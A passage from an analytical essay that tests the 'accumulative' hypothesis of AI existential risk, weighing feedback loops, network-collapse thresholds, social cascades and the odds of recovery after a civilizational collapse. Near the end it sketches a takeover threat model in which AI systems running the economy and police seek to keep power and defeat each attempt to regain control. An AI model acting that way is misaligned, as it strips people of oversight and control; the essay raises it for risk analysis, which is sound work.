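| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
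| 60-day wait | About 2 months later | At least 3.5 months later | 126 days later |

The first two columns come from Lifland, whose longer estimates are for a wait of 60 to 90 days. All the figures come from one model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large, and also assumed, generously, that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement. Still, the direction is clear enough. Researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two", and 126 days is about a third of a year.

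Competition weakens these responses further. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If one developer pauses and its rivals don't, the industry barely slows. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also spread good practices, since companies copy a rival's safety measures to attract staff and customers. This could strengthen the balancing loop over time, but Amodei runs one of the competitors, and the essay's evidence comes mostly from experience in recruiting.

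The speed of a feedback loop matters as much as its strength. If a harm doubles every six months and a regulator needs 18 months to act, the harm will be eight times as large by then, and a rule designed for the original problem may be far too weak. If the harm doubles every three years, it grows by only about 40 percent in the same time. The five-second trading pause worked in 2010 because it was as quick as the selling. No legislature can act that quickly, so fast harms need responses prepared in advance.

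These pauses and delays mostly address the risk in the decisive hypothesis. They slow the arrival of more capable models, but MISTER's early harms come from AI that people already use. Postponing Anthropic's next model, for example, would not prevent fake videos made with last year's software. The balancing feedback relevant to MISTER includes trading pauses, fact-checking, court rulings and better testing of patches. Some of this feedback is strong, but Kasirzadeh's scenario leaves out nearly all of it.

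### Which loops hold up

The trading loop is the only reinforcing loop here with good evidence for both halves, and it lasted minutes. AI's contribution to it is uncertain because the trading programs of 2010 did not learn. The balancing loops are also real, since exchanges halt runaway trading and OpenAI has paused training after incidents, although such training pauses are weak compared with the pace of research.

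The loop between disinformation and distrust is plausible. Researchers have evidence for the first half and a reasonable story about the second, but no estimate of the loop's gain, which is how much it amplifies a change each time around. The race between patches and attackers is also plausible and may be the easiest to measure, since companies could record how quickly attackers exploit each patch and how often hurried fixes fail.

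Kasirzadeh only asserts the escalating loop between surveillance and protest, and the best evidence from China points in the opposite direction. Kasirzadeh also asserts that job losses, distrust and insecurity make one another worse in the years before the collapse in the MISTER scenario. This is the scenario's most important claim, because without it the five problems would merely exist side by side. Someone could accept every link in the table and still doubt that they are strong enough to form a runaway loop.

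Two blackouts in New York offer weak evidence that the condition of a society affects how it handles a shock. The blackout of July 1977 came during a financial crisis and high unemployment, and people looted shops across the city. In August 2003, a much larger blackout hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, including New York, and there was very little looting. Other differences may explain the contrast, since the first blackout began at night and the second in the afternoon, and the city's police and crime levels had also changed. Researchers could compare many blackouts, and a consistent difference between trusting and distrustful cities would support the link MISTER most depends on.

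## Whether there is a threshold

Society could contain every feedback loop in the MISTER story and still decline smoothly, as a lake does when its recycling is weak. To support the claim of a sudden collapse, the accumulative hypothesis needs a model in which a small additional disturbance has a huge effect, and evidence that society resembles that model. Physicists who study networks have come closest to supplying such a model, and Kasirzadeh cites their best-known result.

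### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models a pair of networks, such as a power grid and the computers that control it. Each power station depends on one computer for control, and that computer depends on the same station for electricity. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the one large connected piece of its own network.

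Suppose a storm destroys some stations. Other stations lose their connection to the core of the grid and fail too. When a station fails, its computer also fails. This cuts more computers off from the rest of their network, and the stations that rely on those computers fail. The process continues until a round of failures causes no more, or until nothing is left.

Suppose also that links are placed at random and that a share p of the stations survives the storm. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) compares a single network with two networks that depend on each other. A single network keeps a core as long as p is above 1 divided by the average number of links per node. For the two interdependent networks, p must be above 2.4554 divided by that number. With an average of four links per node, the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.614, so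 the single network can lose 75 percent of its nodes before its core disappears, but the pair can lose only 39 percent.

The collapse of the pair is also abrupt. If P is the share of all nodes in the final core, the equations for four links per node reduce to:

single network: P = p(1 − e^(−4P))

two networks: P = p(1 − e^(−4P))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the core. In the pair, a node needs such a link in both networks, so the chance is squared. Squaring reduces the chance only slightly when the core is large, but greatly when the core is small. If the core contains 1 percent of the nodes, a node has a 4 percent chance of a link to it in one network but only a 0.15 percent chance in both. Small cores therefore cannot sustain themselves, and the pair has either a large core or none.

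| Share that survives the initial damage | Core of a single network | Core of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0 |
| 30% | 9% | 0 |

The failures can slow down so much that they seem to be stopping, then speed up again and destroy the rest of the system. If 60 percent of the stations survive the initial damage, the working part shrinks to 53 percent of all nodes, then to 43, 39, 36 and 34. The failures speed up again after many small steps because there is no level at which they can stop.

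This is the best formal version of Kasirzadeh's claim that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a fragile society. Years of damage could reduce the surviving share from 100 percent to 62 percent, and losing one more percent would then cause a collapse. However, the core would already have shrunk to about a third of its original size, and everyone would notice. In this version of the model, the core just before the collapse never contains more than about half of all nodes, however many links there are. The model also leaves out repairs, although a real grid operator would be reconnecting stations throughout those years.

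A few very well-connected hubs make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. Hubs help a single network survive random damage because most failures miss them, but in a pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it. This could matter for an economy that runs on a handful of cloud companies, if those companies depend on ordinary local infrastructure.

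### Backup power and geography

Real networks rarely depend on each other completely; some computers, for example, have emergency generators. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, found that if few enough nodes depend on the other network, failures still cascade but the core shrinks gradually to nothing. Havlin and colleagues describe this as a change from an abrupt transition to a continuous one.

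Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, worked out where the change happens when the initial damage strikes both networks equally. With four links per node, the jump disappears if half the nodes or fewer are dependent. Solving their equation for several levels of dependence gives:

| Share of nodes that depend on the other network | Share of each network that must survive | Core just before the end |
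|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78% | 31% |
| 80% | 71% | 23% |
| 60% | 59% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | Fades to nothing |
| 25% | 33% | Fades to nothing |

The 78 percent in the top row agrees with the earlier threshold of 61 percent, because 0.78 × 0.78 is about 0.61.

These figures are for random networks, in which a station in Lisbon is as likely to have a link to Helsinki as to the next town. For networks laid out like a street grid, Bashan and colleagues found that any dependence, however slight, produces an abrupt collapse. This is less alarming for real power grids, which are tied to geography, because the study assigned partners at random, so a computer might rely on a power station hundreds of miles away. *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* (2011) reports that coupling two networks does not generally make the collapse more abrupt, and that the effect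 depends on how the links are arranged.

Losing a node also does less additional damage when the networks overlap, meaning that nodes linked in one network have partners linked in the other. *Percolation in real interdependent networks* (2015) shows that pairs of networks with enough shared links decline smoothly. A review, *Explosive transitions in complex networks' structure and dynamics* (2016), gives examples from human proteins and the nervous system of a worm, and says that air routes between major US airports seem to have the same protection.

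The most damaging test used a model of the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) built an artificial communication network by copying the grid and rewiring 10 percent of the links. They then disabled nodes at random and compared the model of mutual dependence with others in which electricity obeys the laws of physics, so that when a line fails, its load shifts to other lines and may overload them.

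In the model of mutual dependence, more coupling always made the system more fragile. In two of the three physical models, it made the system more robust, because operators could use the communication network to spot overloaded lines and reduce demand before the overload spread. Buldyrev and colleagues had left out this use of the network. Coupling made the system more fragile only in the third physical model, where a power station shuts down immediately if it loses contact, which Korkali and colleagues say departs a long way from industry standards.

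The Polish figures also come to about 2.42 links per node, which is below 2.4554. According to the formula for random networks, two fully dependent networks this sparse would have no core even before any damage. Poland's grid works, so the formula is a poor guide to real grids.

This doesn't make the MISTER blackout impossible. Korkali and colleagues tested random failures, but an attacker might deliberately disable the communications that operators need. They also found that the grid by itself was more vulnerable to overloads than simple models of contagion suggest, although it failed more gradually as the initial damage increased. But the widely cited jump is weak evidence that a cyberattack would have a similar effect.

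### What researchers have measured

The model's usual illustration is the blackout that affected all of Italy on 28 September 2003. Buldyrev and colleagues placed power stations and communication servers at their real locations, then assumed that each server depended on the nearest station. In their example, one failed station turns off four servers, whose loss disconnects three more, and the damage eventually covers more than half the system. Whether there is a jump depends on which station each server relies on, and that is a guess.

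Physicists have measured a jump of this kind in a laboratory. *Interdependent Superconducting Networks* (Bonamassa, 2022) describes two thin superconductors separated by an insulating film. Heat from one can stop the other from superconducting, just as a failed station stops its computer. When heat could pass between them, both layers switched abruptly and showed hysteresis. *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems* (2024) reports that small samples changed smoothly because they gave off too little heat, while larger ones jumped. *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems* (2025) describes a later experiment that produced the same behaviour in a single layer.

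These experiments show that mutual dependence can create a threshold in a real material. Whether a given material has one depends on its size and how strongly its parts affect each other. Nobody has comparable measurements for banks, hospitals or governments.

### Harm that spreads between people

MISTER also depends on a threshold in how people behave. *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, July 2026) models an institution, such as a bank or a police department, whose members are not inclined to do harm but may start if enough colleagues do. Each member joins in once pressure from colleagues reaches a personal threshold, and never stops. The paper is not about AI, but a defender of the accumulative view could argue that AI adds to the pressure on people to behave badly.

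Harris and Topaz begin with an older example. In a group of ten people, one will join in without company, another will join once one other person has, and so on up to the last, who needs nine others. Each person who joins prompts the next, until all ten have joined. If five people instead need no company and the other five need nine others, the average number needed is still 4.5, but only five people join. A survey that reported only the average level of trust or caution would give the same result for both groups.

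For a large institution, Harris and Topaz derive a single critical number:

λ₀ = α × f(0⁺)

Here α is the pressure a member would feel if everyone else were doing harm, and f(0⁺) measures how many members are almost ready to start. Their product is the average number of people each wrongdoer recruits, which is the same quantity as the loop gain in the lake model. Suppose 0.5 percent of members would start at a pressure of 0.01 or less, so that f(0⁺) is about 0.5. If α is 1, the product is 0.5 and a small outbreak fades, but if α is 3, the product is 1.5 and the outbreak grows.

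Passing 1 does not have to cause a jump, however. Elsewhere in the paper, Harris and Topaz use thresholds that follow an exponential distribution, in which low thresholds are the most common. The share of members who end up doing harm then follows the same equation as the one for an undamaged single network, with λ₀ in place of the number of links. That share is about 2 percent when λ₀ is 1.01, 18 percent when it is 1.1, and 58 percent when it is 1.5. A small rise past 1 therefore does only a little harm, and an institution that noticed in time could limit the damage.

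An institution with λ₀ below 1 can still collapse abruptly after a large shock. Suppose α is 1 and everyone's threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.35. Nobody's threshold is near zero, so λ₀ is zero. If a shock pushes 10 percent of members into harmful behaviour, nobody follows, but if it pushes 35 percent, everyone does. Harris and Topaz acknowledge that their result concerns only small disturbances.

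Their most interesting result for MISTER is that division between groups can let wrongdoing spread. Suppose wrongdoing would spread in one group (with a value of 1.3) and fade in another (0.6). If each group influences the other as much as itself, the combined value is 0.95 and small outbreaks fade. If 80 percent of influence stays within each group, the value rises to about 1.09 and they grow. The change from fading to growing happens at about 65 percent. Polarization could therefore make a society unstable without making any individual more willing to do harm. But mixing can also spread harm to a group that would otherwise have stayed safe. All these numbers are illustrative, and Harris and Topaz did not measure α or anyone's threshold.

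### A civilization in five variables

Cattani (2026), in *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition*, tried to model a whole civilization. Lotka–Volterra equations originally described predators and their prey, with the growth of each population depending on the size of the other. In Cattani's June 2026 version, the variables are complexity (C), informational entropy (H), pressure (P), resilience (R) and legitimacy (L), and each affects the others after a delay. Cattani combines them into an index of instability:

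Ω = 0.35C + 0.30H + 0.35P − 0.30R − 0.25L

The civilization counts as unstable if Ω reaches 0.25. Cattani chose that number and all the weights, and nothing in the equations changes when Ω passes it. In one simulation, Ω passes 0.25 at about time 33. If Cattani had chosen 0.5, the civilization in that same simulation would have become "unstable" at about time 57. The threshold is therefore an alarm level, not a point at which a stable state disappears.

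Cattani also changed too much at once in a "collapse-like" run to show which changes mattered. Compared with the stable run, the listed destabilizing effects were three or four times as strong, the listed stabilizing ones were cut by half or more, and the delay rose from 1 to 10. The index then rises steeply and levels off at exactly 5. Cattani says the aim was not to fit the model to history.

Even the run's final level is doubtful. Ω equals exactly 5 if complexity, entropy and pressure are all 5 while resilience and legitimacy are zero. But if the growth and self-regulation rates are those of the stable run, the equations have no steady state of that kind, and the first three variables would keep growing. The plateau looks more like a limit set in the code than a collapsed state the model predicts.

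The paper does contain a real threshold for slow responses. Suppose a government corrects a problem at a rate a, but acts on information that is δ years old. The correction works if aδ is below π/2, or about 1.57. Above that, the government keeps pushing after the problem has gone, then overcorrects in the other direction, and the swings get larger each time. At a rate of 1 per year, the longest safe delay is about 19 months. At a rate of 2, it is about 9 months, so acting more forcefully on old information can make things worse.

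Delays could help explain why balancing feedback sometimes fails, and researchers can measure them. Omelchenko, who modelled support for radical parties, cites an audit of integration courses in Germany. The average wait rose from 17 weeks in 2016 to 30.5 weeks in 2019, although the law set a target of six weeks. But growing swings between too much and too little regulation are a different danger from the collapse in MISTER, where society does not recover.

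### Perrier's fold

In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) applied catastrophe theory directly to AI. The state variable x might be how misaligned an AI system is, and the control parameter α might be computing power, the system's power, its "agenticness", or the strength of attacks on its safeguards. Perrier says the choice is open to debate. In the model, the system jumps from a safe state to a very harmful one when α passes a critical value. Because the model describes one AI system, it is closer to the decisive hypothesis than to the accumulative one, though somebody could reinterpret x as the condition of a society.

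Perrier's working example is the potential V = x³ − αx. The system settles at the local minimum of V, where x = √(α/3). The critical value of α is zero, and x approaches zero as α falls towards it. For example, x is 0.1 when α is 0.03, and 0.01 when α is 0.0003. But the proof of the main theorem assumes that x becomes infinite as α falls towards the critical value, which contradicts the example.

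The example also lacks the safe state that the system is supposed to lose. When α is below zero, V has no valley. Raising α therefore creates a stable state, whereas Perrier wants to show one being lost.

Even if we accept the infinite jump, the theorem doesn't establish its conclusion that the chance of an enormous loss is practically the same as the chance of crossing the threshold. Suppose α is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the loss is 1/α whenever α is above zero. The chance of crossing the threshold is then 50 percent, but a loss above 100 requires α to be between 0 and 0.01, which has a chance of 0.5 percent. Perrier's formula instead counts every value above 0.01 and gives 49.5 percent, about a hundred times too high.

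With the square root from the example, losses are large only when α is far above the threshold, so their probability depends on how often α is that high. Perrier also uses this version when deriving a "heavy tail" of rare, enormous losses, although the theorem requires the opposite.

Part of the idea still holds, because if losses occur only above the threshold, the chance of a large loss cannot be greater than the chance of crossing it. Perrier also mentions a weaker assumption, in which the jump is large but finite. A potential with two valleys, like the one behind the prison model's cusp, would satisfy this assumption. If every jump did serious damage, the chance of serious damage would then equal the chance of crossing. But someone would still need to show that AI systems behave this way. As evidence of sudden change, Perrier cites research on how AI performance improves with computing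 power, but that research mostly finds power laws, which are smooth curves.

### What someone would have to measure

In these models, mutual dependence can create a threshold if enough nodes are dependent and the links are arranged badly, and social pressure can create one if people's individual thresholds cluster in the middle. No one has shown that a society meets either condition.

| Model | What determines the threshold | What to measure |
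|---|---|---|
| Buldyrev and colleagues | Links per node, share of dependent nodes, and overlap | Which substations and communication sites need each other, and how long their backup power lasts |
| Harris and Topaz | Peer pressure and the spread of personal thresholds | How many people follow after shocks of different sizes |
| Cattani's delayed correction | Strength of the response multiplied by its delay | Time from a harm to the response, and how much of the harm the response removes |
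| Perrier | Not known | A control parameter, then evidence that an AI system's behaviour jumps as it changes |

Infrastructure is the best place to start looking for a threshold, because engineers can count the dependencies. They could record the dependencies in one region, simulate failures with realistic physics, and check the results against past blackouts. If the simulation reproduced those blackouts and also showed a sudden jump in failures at some level of damage, that would be good evidence of a threshold in that region's infrastructure, but not of one for civilization, which would also need a threshold in markets, politics and trust.

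Researchers could then ask whether AI is moving infrastructure towards the point where collapse becomes abrupt. Suppose two random networks have four links per node, and 40 percent of the nodes in each depend on nodes in the other. Each network can lose about 58 percent of its nodes before its core disappears, and the core shrinks gradually. If companies hand more control to AI systems that need constant power and communications, and the dependent share rises to 60 percent, each network can lose only 41 percent of its nodes before the core collapses abruptly. As with the falling reserves of Vredenburgh's banks, nothing would fail while the dependence was growing. This version of the accumulative hypothesis is more definite than Kasirzadeh's, and researchers could check whether dependence was growing by counting dependencies every few years.

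The social half is much harder to test. Nobody has a unit for the pressure that makes people stop cooperating, and experimenters cannot push a third of a country into misconduct to see whether others follow. They could study smaller shocks, such as bank runs or outbreaks of tax evasion, and check whether the larger ones spread disproportionately further. If the spread stayed proportional to the size of the shock across a wide range, that would count against a threshold within that range, though one might still exist beyond it.

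## Whether a collapse would be irreversible

After a collapse, a society might rebuild in a century, in ten thousand years, or never. Only the last of these would be an existential catastrophe, so besides its feedback loops and thresholds, the accumulative hypothesis needs a reason why nobody would ever recover. Writers on AI risk often use "irreversible" for something much weaker. The word has at least four meanings:

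| Meaning | What it would take to reverse the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to undo | Time | The population of the city of Rome after the fifth century |
| Too costly to undo | More than anyone is willing to spend | A ministry that dismissed its experts and won't pay to train new ones |
| Impossible without outside help | Somebody the change has not affected | A lake that stays green without any inflow until people change its fish |
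| Permanent | Nothing that survivors or their descendants could do would be enough | Extinction |

The accumulative hypothesis requires a collapse to be irreversible in the fourth sense. Hysteresis makes recovery difficult, which is only the second sense. Even the lake that never clears by itself is irreversible only in the third sense, because people outside it can restock it. After a worldwide collapse, there would be no one outside to help. But help can also come from inside a damaged society, for example from farmers who never depended on the failed banks, so a worldwide collapse is not automatically permanent.

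### Why failed recovery needs its own argument

A failure-mode analysis lists the steps by which something could go wrong and what might stop each one. In the one they published in October 2026, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki insist that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence that recovery would fail. They split existential risk into two parts:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

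Q is the chance that humanity, after a civilization-scale catastrophe, avoids extinction and does not permanently lose either the capacity to rebuild or influence over its future. The Sienickis estimate none of these quantities. In a made-up example where a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance, the first part of the risk falls from 5 percent to 0.3 percent if Q rises from 50 percent to 97 percent.

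The MISTER scenario is almost entirely about the chance of a catastrophe. Every step in it could be plausible without being evidence about Q.

The Sienickis add that failure to recover by some date does not prove that a collapse is permanent, and that recovery does not require restoring today's institutions or technology. Survivors who built a quite different civilization with a future worth having would count as having recovered.

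### Past collapses and the connected world

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity going extinct or being permanently ruined. The video channel A Happier World gives several examples in its summary of a chapter from *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by the philosopher William MacAskill. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and the population took two centuries to recover, but the plague did little harm to Europe's technological and economic development. Hiroshima regained its population within about a decade of the atomic bomb. Rome's population recovered much more slowly and passed its ancient peak only in the 1930s, about 1,400 years after the western empire fell.

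Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

The COVID-19 pandemic is good evidence of fast global spread, but the world also recovered quickly. The International Monetary Fund estimates that world output fell by about 3 percent in 2020 and grew by about 6 percent in 2021, which left it nearly 3 percent higher than in 2019. Growth of 3 percent in both years would have left it about 6 percent higher, so the pandemic did reduce output, but it came nowhere near causing a collapse. Global connections also helped the recovery. Scientists in China published the virus's genome in January 2020, and by December people in Britain and the United States were receiving vaccines based on it.

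COVID-19 is also weak evidence that a collapse would be reversible. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, roughly 0.2 percent of the world's population. Recovery from a shock that size doesn't show that people would recover from one that stopped electricity, trade and government all at once.

Kasirzadeh's reply does weaken the historical argument in one respect. Past societies often recovered with help from neighbours who had not collapsed. When the western Roman Empire fell, the eastern one lasted almost another thousand years, and scholars in the Islamic world preserved and extended Greek science. A global collapse might leave no such neighbours. We also would not be discussing this in an industrial society if a permanent global collapse had already happened, so the record of recoveries is partly a selection effect.

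However, the reply only addresses how far a collapse would spread, when the objection is about how long it would last. Connections between countries could explain why they all collapsed at once, but we would still need to know why none of them recovered.

A society's inexperience with downturns might make a collapse harder to reverse. Philip Riris and colleagues (2024) studied archaeological records of population from 16 parts of the world, covering up to 30,000 years, and found that populations that had suffered more frequent downturns recovered better from later ones. Modern industrial society has never had to restart from a worldwide collapse, which is some reason to expect a slow recovery, but the populations in the study did recover.

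### Could survivors rebuild?

Most researchers who have studied the question are fairly optimistic about recovery. Ord, in *The Precipice*, points out that civilization arose independently at least seven times, and that survivors would have crops, livestock, tools and scrap metal that the founders of the first civilizations lacked. Haydn Belfield's chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023) concludes that an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but that nobody can rule it out.

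The most detailed attempt to estimate how likely recovery is comes from Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (2022). Rodriguez wrote it as a rough draft in 2019 and 2020 and warned on publication that parts were probably wrong. She assumed pessimistically that survivors lose both industry and farming and go back to hunting and gathering, then asked what they would need to rebuild.

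Even if 99 percent of humanity died, about 80 million people would be left, which A Happier World compares to the world's population in 2500 BC. According to a summary of Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, even 300 survivors could potentially restore the population.

**Knowledge.** People can lose useful skills even with examples in front of them. Europeans could see the Pantheon but, by Rodriguez's account, mostly could not build in concrete until 1824, and islanders in Vanuatu forgot for generations how to make seaworthy canoes. Small groups are especially vulnerable because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers, and a small group has few pupils who do better. But modern survivors would have books. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries, around 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions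 and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Survivors could learn germ theory and crop rotation from books more easily than a surgeon's practical skill.

The sources disagree most about coal. A Happier World shares Bostrom's worry about it and warns that 80 million people would find it extremely hard to industrialize without easily reached deposits. Rodriguez thinks there is enough coal for at least one more attempt at industrializing. One open-pit mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850, and survivors could also make charcoal from wood. But she doubts the resources would last through many collapses.

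**Industry.** Farming began independently in several regions within about 5,000 years, which suggests that people would develop it again in a suitable climate. The industrial revolution happened only once, and historians disagree about whether ancient Rome or Song-dynasty China came close to one. Rodriguez calculates that a second one would take about 90,000 years on average if the first had only a 10 percent chance of happening as soon as it did. Her less pessimistic figure is 10,000 years.

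She then estimated how much faster, or slower, a second attempt would be:

| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover materials, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
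| All of these multiplied together | About 3 to 90 times |

With this speed-up, recovery would take between 100 and 33,000 years. To turn that into a probability, Rodriguez asked whether a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, would kill everyone first. Her results match a simple race. If recovery takes T years on average and natural extinction takes L years on average, each with a constant chance per year, then

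chance that recovery comes first = L / (L + T)

The long survival of the human genus suggests that L is at least 870,000 years. If T is 30,000 years, the chance of recovery is then about 97 percent, and for her fastest recoveries it is 99.99 percent. If we use only the shorter record of our own species, L could be as low as 14,000 years, and the chance with T at 30,000 falls to 32 percent. But the true L is almost certainly higher than 14,000, so 32 percent is closer to a worst case than a best guess.

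The most important row in the table is surviving institutions and values, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. It is also the advantage that an accumulative collapse would be most likely to destroy, since in MISTER trust in institutions collapses before the blackout. Without that row, the total speed-up ranges from about 0.5 to 9 times, so the second attempt could be slower than the first. In the worst case, T rises to about 165,000 years, but with L at 870,000, recovery still comes first 84 percent of the time.

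The race includes only natural dangers, but survivors might also inherit engineered diseases and a damaged climate, which could matter more. If these raised the chance of extinction to 1 in 20,000 per year and recovery took 30,000 years, the chance of recovery would be 40 percent. After writing the draft, Rodriguez came to think stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

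The calculation also assumes that recovery has some chance of happening every year, so it would eventually happen if nothing killed everyone first. This excludes a true trap, in which survivors could never industrialize no matter how long they lived. Rodriguez considers one possible trap, in which people grow barely enough food to live on and dare not risk a harvest on new methods. Books should make that trap easier to escape, since survivors would not have to invent the methods themselves.

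People can also improve the odds of recovery before a collapse. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilizations that collapse and recover, and treats the share of knowledge and resources that survives and the delay before rebuilding as things a society can change. The Svalbard seed vault, which holds over a million samples, and stores of essential technical knowledge would increase the share that survives and shorten the delay. AI could make a collapse last longer if people relied on it for answers and stopped printing manuals and training engineers. Researchers could track this by counting how many people can still run a power station or a water plant without AI.

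### Skills that disappear when machines do the work

The "reversibility threshold" is the best-developed proposal for how dependence on AI could become irreversible. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (March 2026) describes governments that lurch from one visible crisis to the next, let AI make more of their decisions, and lose the experts who could have challenged it. Each year, human decision-making capacity C changes as follows:

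next year's C = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

Here D is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation. If AI makes all of them and people's capacity goes unused, C falls by 17 percent a year, and about 6 percent of it is left after 15 years. Sahoo's simulations reach the threshold in 15 to 20 years with these erosion rates, and in 8 to 50 years with others. Because a threshold appears in every case, Sahoo concludes that it is robust.

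But the equation assumes the permanent loss it is supposed to explain. It has no term for training or relearning, so capacity (C) can only fall or stay the same. Even if a government stopped using AI altogether and put every remaining expert to work, C would stay where it was.

The result changes if we add training that restores 5 percent of the missing capacity each year. Under full delegation, C then levels off at about 23 percent instead of reaching zero. If the government takes its decisions back, half of the missing capacity returns in about 14 years. To support the claim of irreversibility, Sahoo would need evidence that relearning becomes impossible, for example because nobody is left who can teach.

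Sahoo's evidence doesn't show that a collapse would be irreversible. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never returned to its old level despite the economic recovery. Sahoo also puts prevention at 86 percent of all federal spending in 2007, which cannot be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year. In any case, a budget that stays low for 17 years could reflect what politicians wanted, and Congress could raise it next year.

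Sahoo's own definition of the threshold also doesn't require permanence, only that rebuilding be too costly, which is the second meaning of irreversible. Societies sometimes make efforts that seemed unthinkable a few years earlier. At the height of the Second World War, the United States spent around 40 percent of its output on the military. People who realized that they were losing control of their government might make a similar effort, if they still could.

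### When switching the system off is not enough

Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, describes dependence that builds up inside a single organization. In one example, a public agency uses AI to score the risk of each case, such as a welfare claim. Officers accept the scores because that is quicker than challenging them. Managers then write the scores into the agency's procedures and, since the system seems reliable, move staff away from reviews and appeals. Engineers retrain the model on records that its own scores have shaped. Everyone has acted reasonably, but people who want to appeal may find nobody able to hear their case.

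Basir represents this as a Petri net, a diagram in which repeated events move tokens between boxes, so reliance or lost oversight can accumulate. At some point the agency reaches "practical irreversibility". Turning off the software would not return the agency to its earlier state, because the reviewers have gone and the records no longer show what would have happened without the scores. Restoring it takes outside intervention, such as a policy reset or an order that overrides the automated system.

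This is the third meaning of irreversible, and for one agency it is not very alarming, because a court or legislature can order the agency to hire reviewers again. The danger grows if courts and legislatures come to depend on AI in the same way, since each would then need help from another institution with the same problem. Basir's model doesn't show that this would happen everywhere at once. Like Sahoo's equation, the model includes no means of recovery, since none of the six events Basir lists for the agency rebuilds its capacity for review.

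Basir argues more generally that if a system can reach a bad state through some sequence of ordinary steps, and keeps running without limit, it will probably reach that state eventually. The same reasoning applies to recovery. If survivors have a 1 percent chance each year of beginning a lasting recovery, the chance that they do so within 500 years is over 99 percent. A loss is permanent only if the chance of recovery is zero or keeps shrinking. If the chance were 10 percent in the first year and halved every year after that, survivors would have only about a 19 percent chance of ever recovering.

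### Collapse or loss of control

After a collapse, the yearly chance of recovery might fall for a while as machines rust and the last engineers die. But books in dry places can last for centuries, populations can grow again, and nobody would be trying to stop the survivors. Different regions could try separately, and only one would have to succeed. A collapse could therefore be very slow to undo, but there is no good argument that it would be permanent unless it led to extinction or ruined the climate for farming.

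A permanent loss of control can happen without a collapse, and in that case there is a better reason to expect the chance of recovery to keep shrinking. Suppose that AI systems run the economy and the police, and either seek to keep their power or serve rulers who do. They would not age as human dictators do, and they could detect each attempt to regain control, learn from it and make the next one harder.

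Rodriguez's discussion of recovery supports this contrast. She thought survivors were very unlikely to reject technology forever, because every group would have to agree to do so and keep agreeing. Enforcing that choice worldwide would probably require advanced weapons and surveillance. A collapse destroys those tools, whereas a loss of control can leave them working.

The argument is much weaker for gradual disempowerment in which people come to rely on AI and nobody enforces the result. The Sienickis point out that people can delegate a great deal and still be able to change the rules. Without an opponent, people might relearn old skills, replace the systems one at a time, or build new institutions. A large technical failure could even help them, because although society might suffer terribly if the AI systems stopped working, the survivors would be making the decisions again.

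The loss-of-influence version therefore has the stronger case for permanence, if someone or something actively keeps people out of power. That condition reintroduces much of what made the decisive view controversial, because it requires either AI that seeks to stay in control or rulers whose AI is capable enough that they don't need human support.

Belfield thinks the more important question about a recovered world is which political and ethical systems would dominate it, because they might be much worse than today's. A collapse could give a small group with working AI and weapons the chance to take over while everyone else was struggling to find food. Civilization might then rebuild its cities and power stations within a century under a regime that nobody could ever remove. That outcome could be existential because the regime would be permanent, even though civilization had recovered from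 the collapse that helped it take power.

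## Whether the approach of a collapse could be detected

A lake that is about to turn green can look nearly as clear as it did years earlier, but it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which is called **critical slowing down**. Near a fold, reinforcing feedback almost cancels balancing feedback, so the net push back to the clear state is weak. If societies behave in the same way, researchers could watch for slower recovery without knowing where the threshold is. Kasirzadeh wants such monitoring, but researchers would first have to show that it works.

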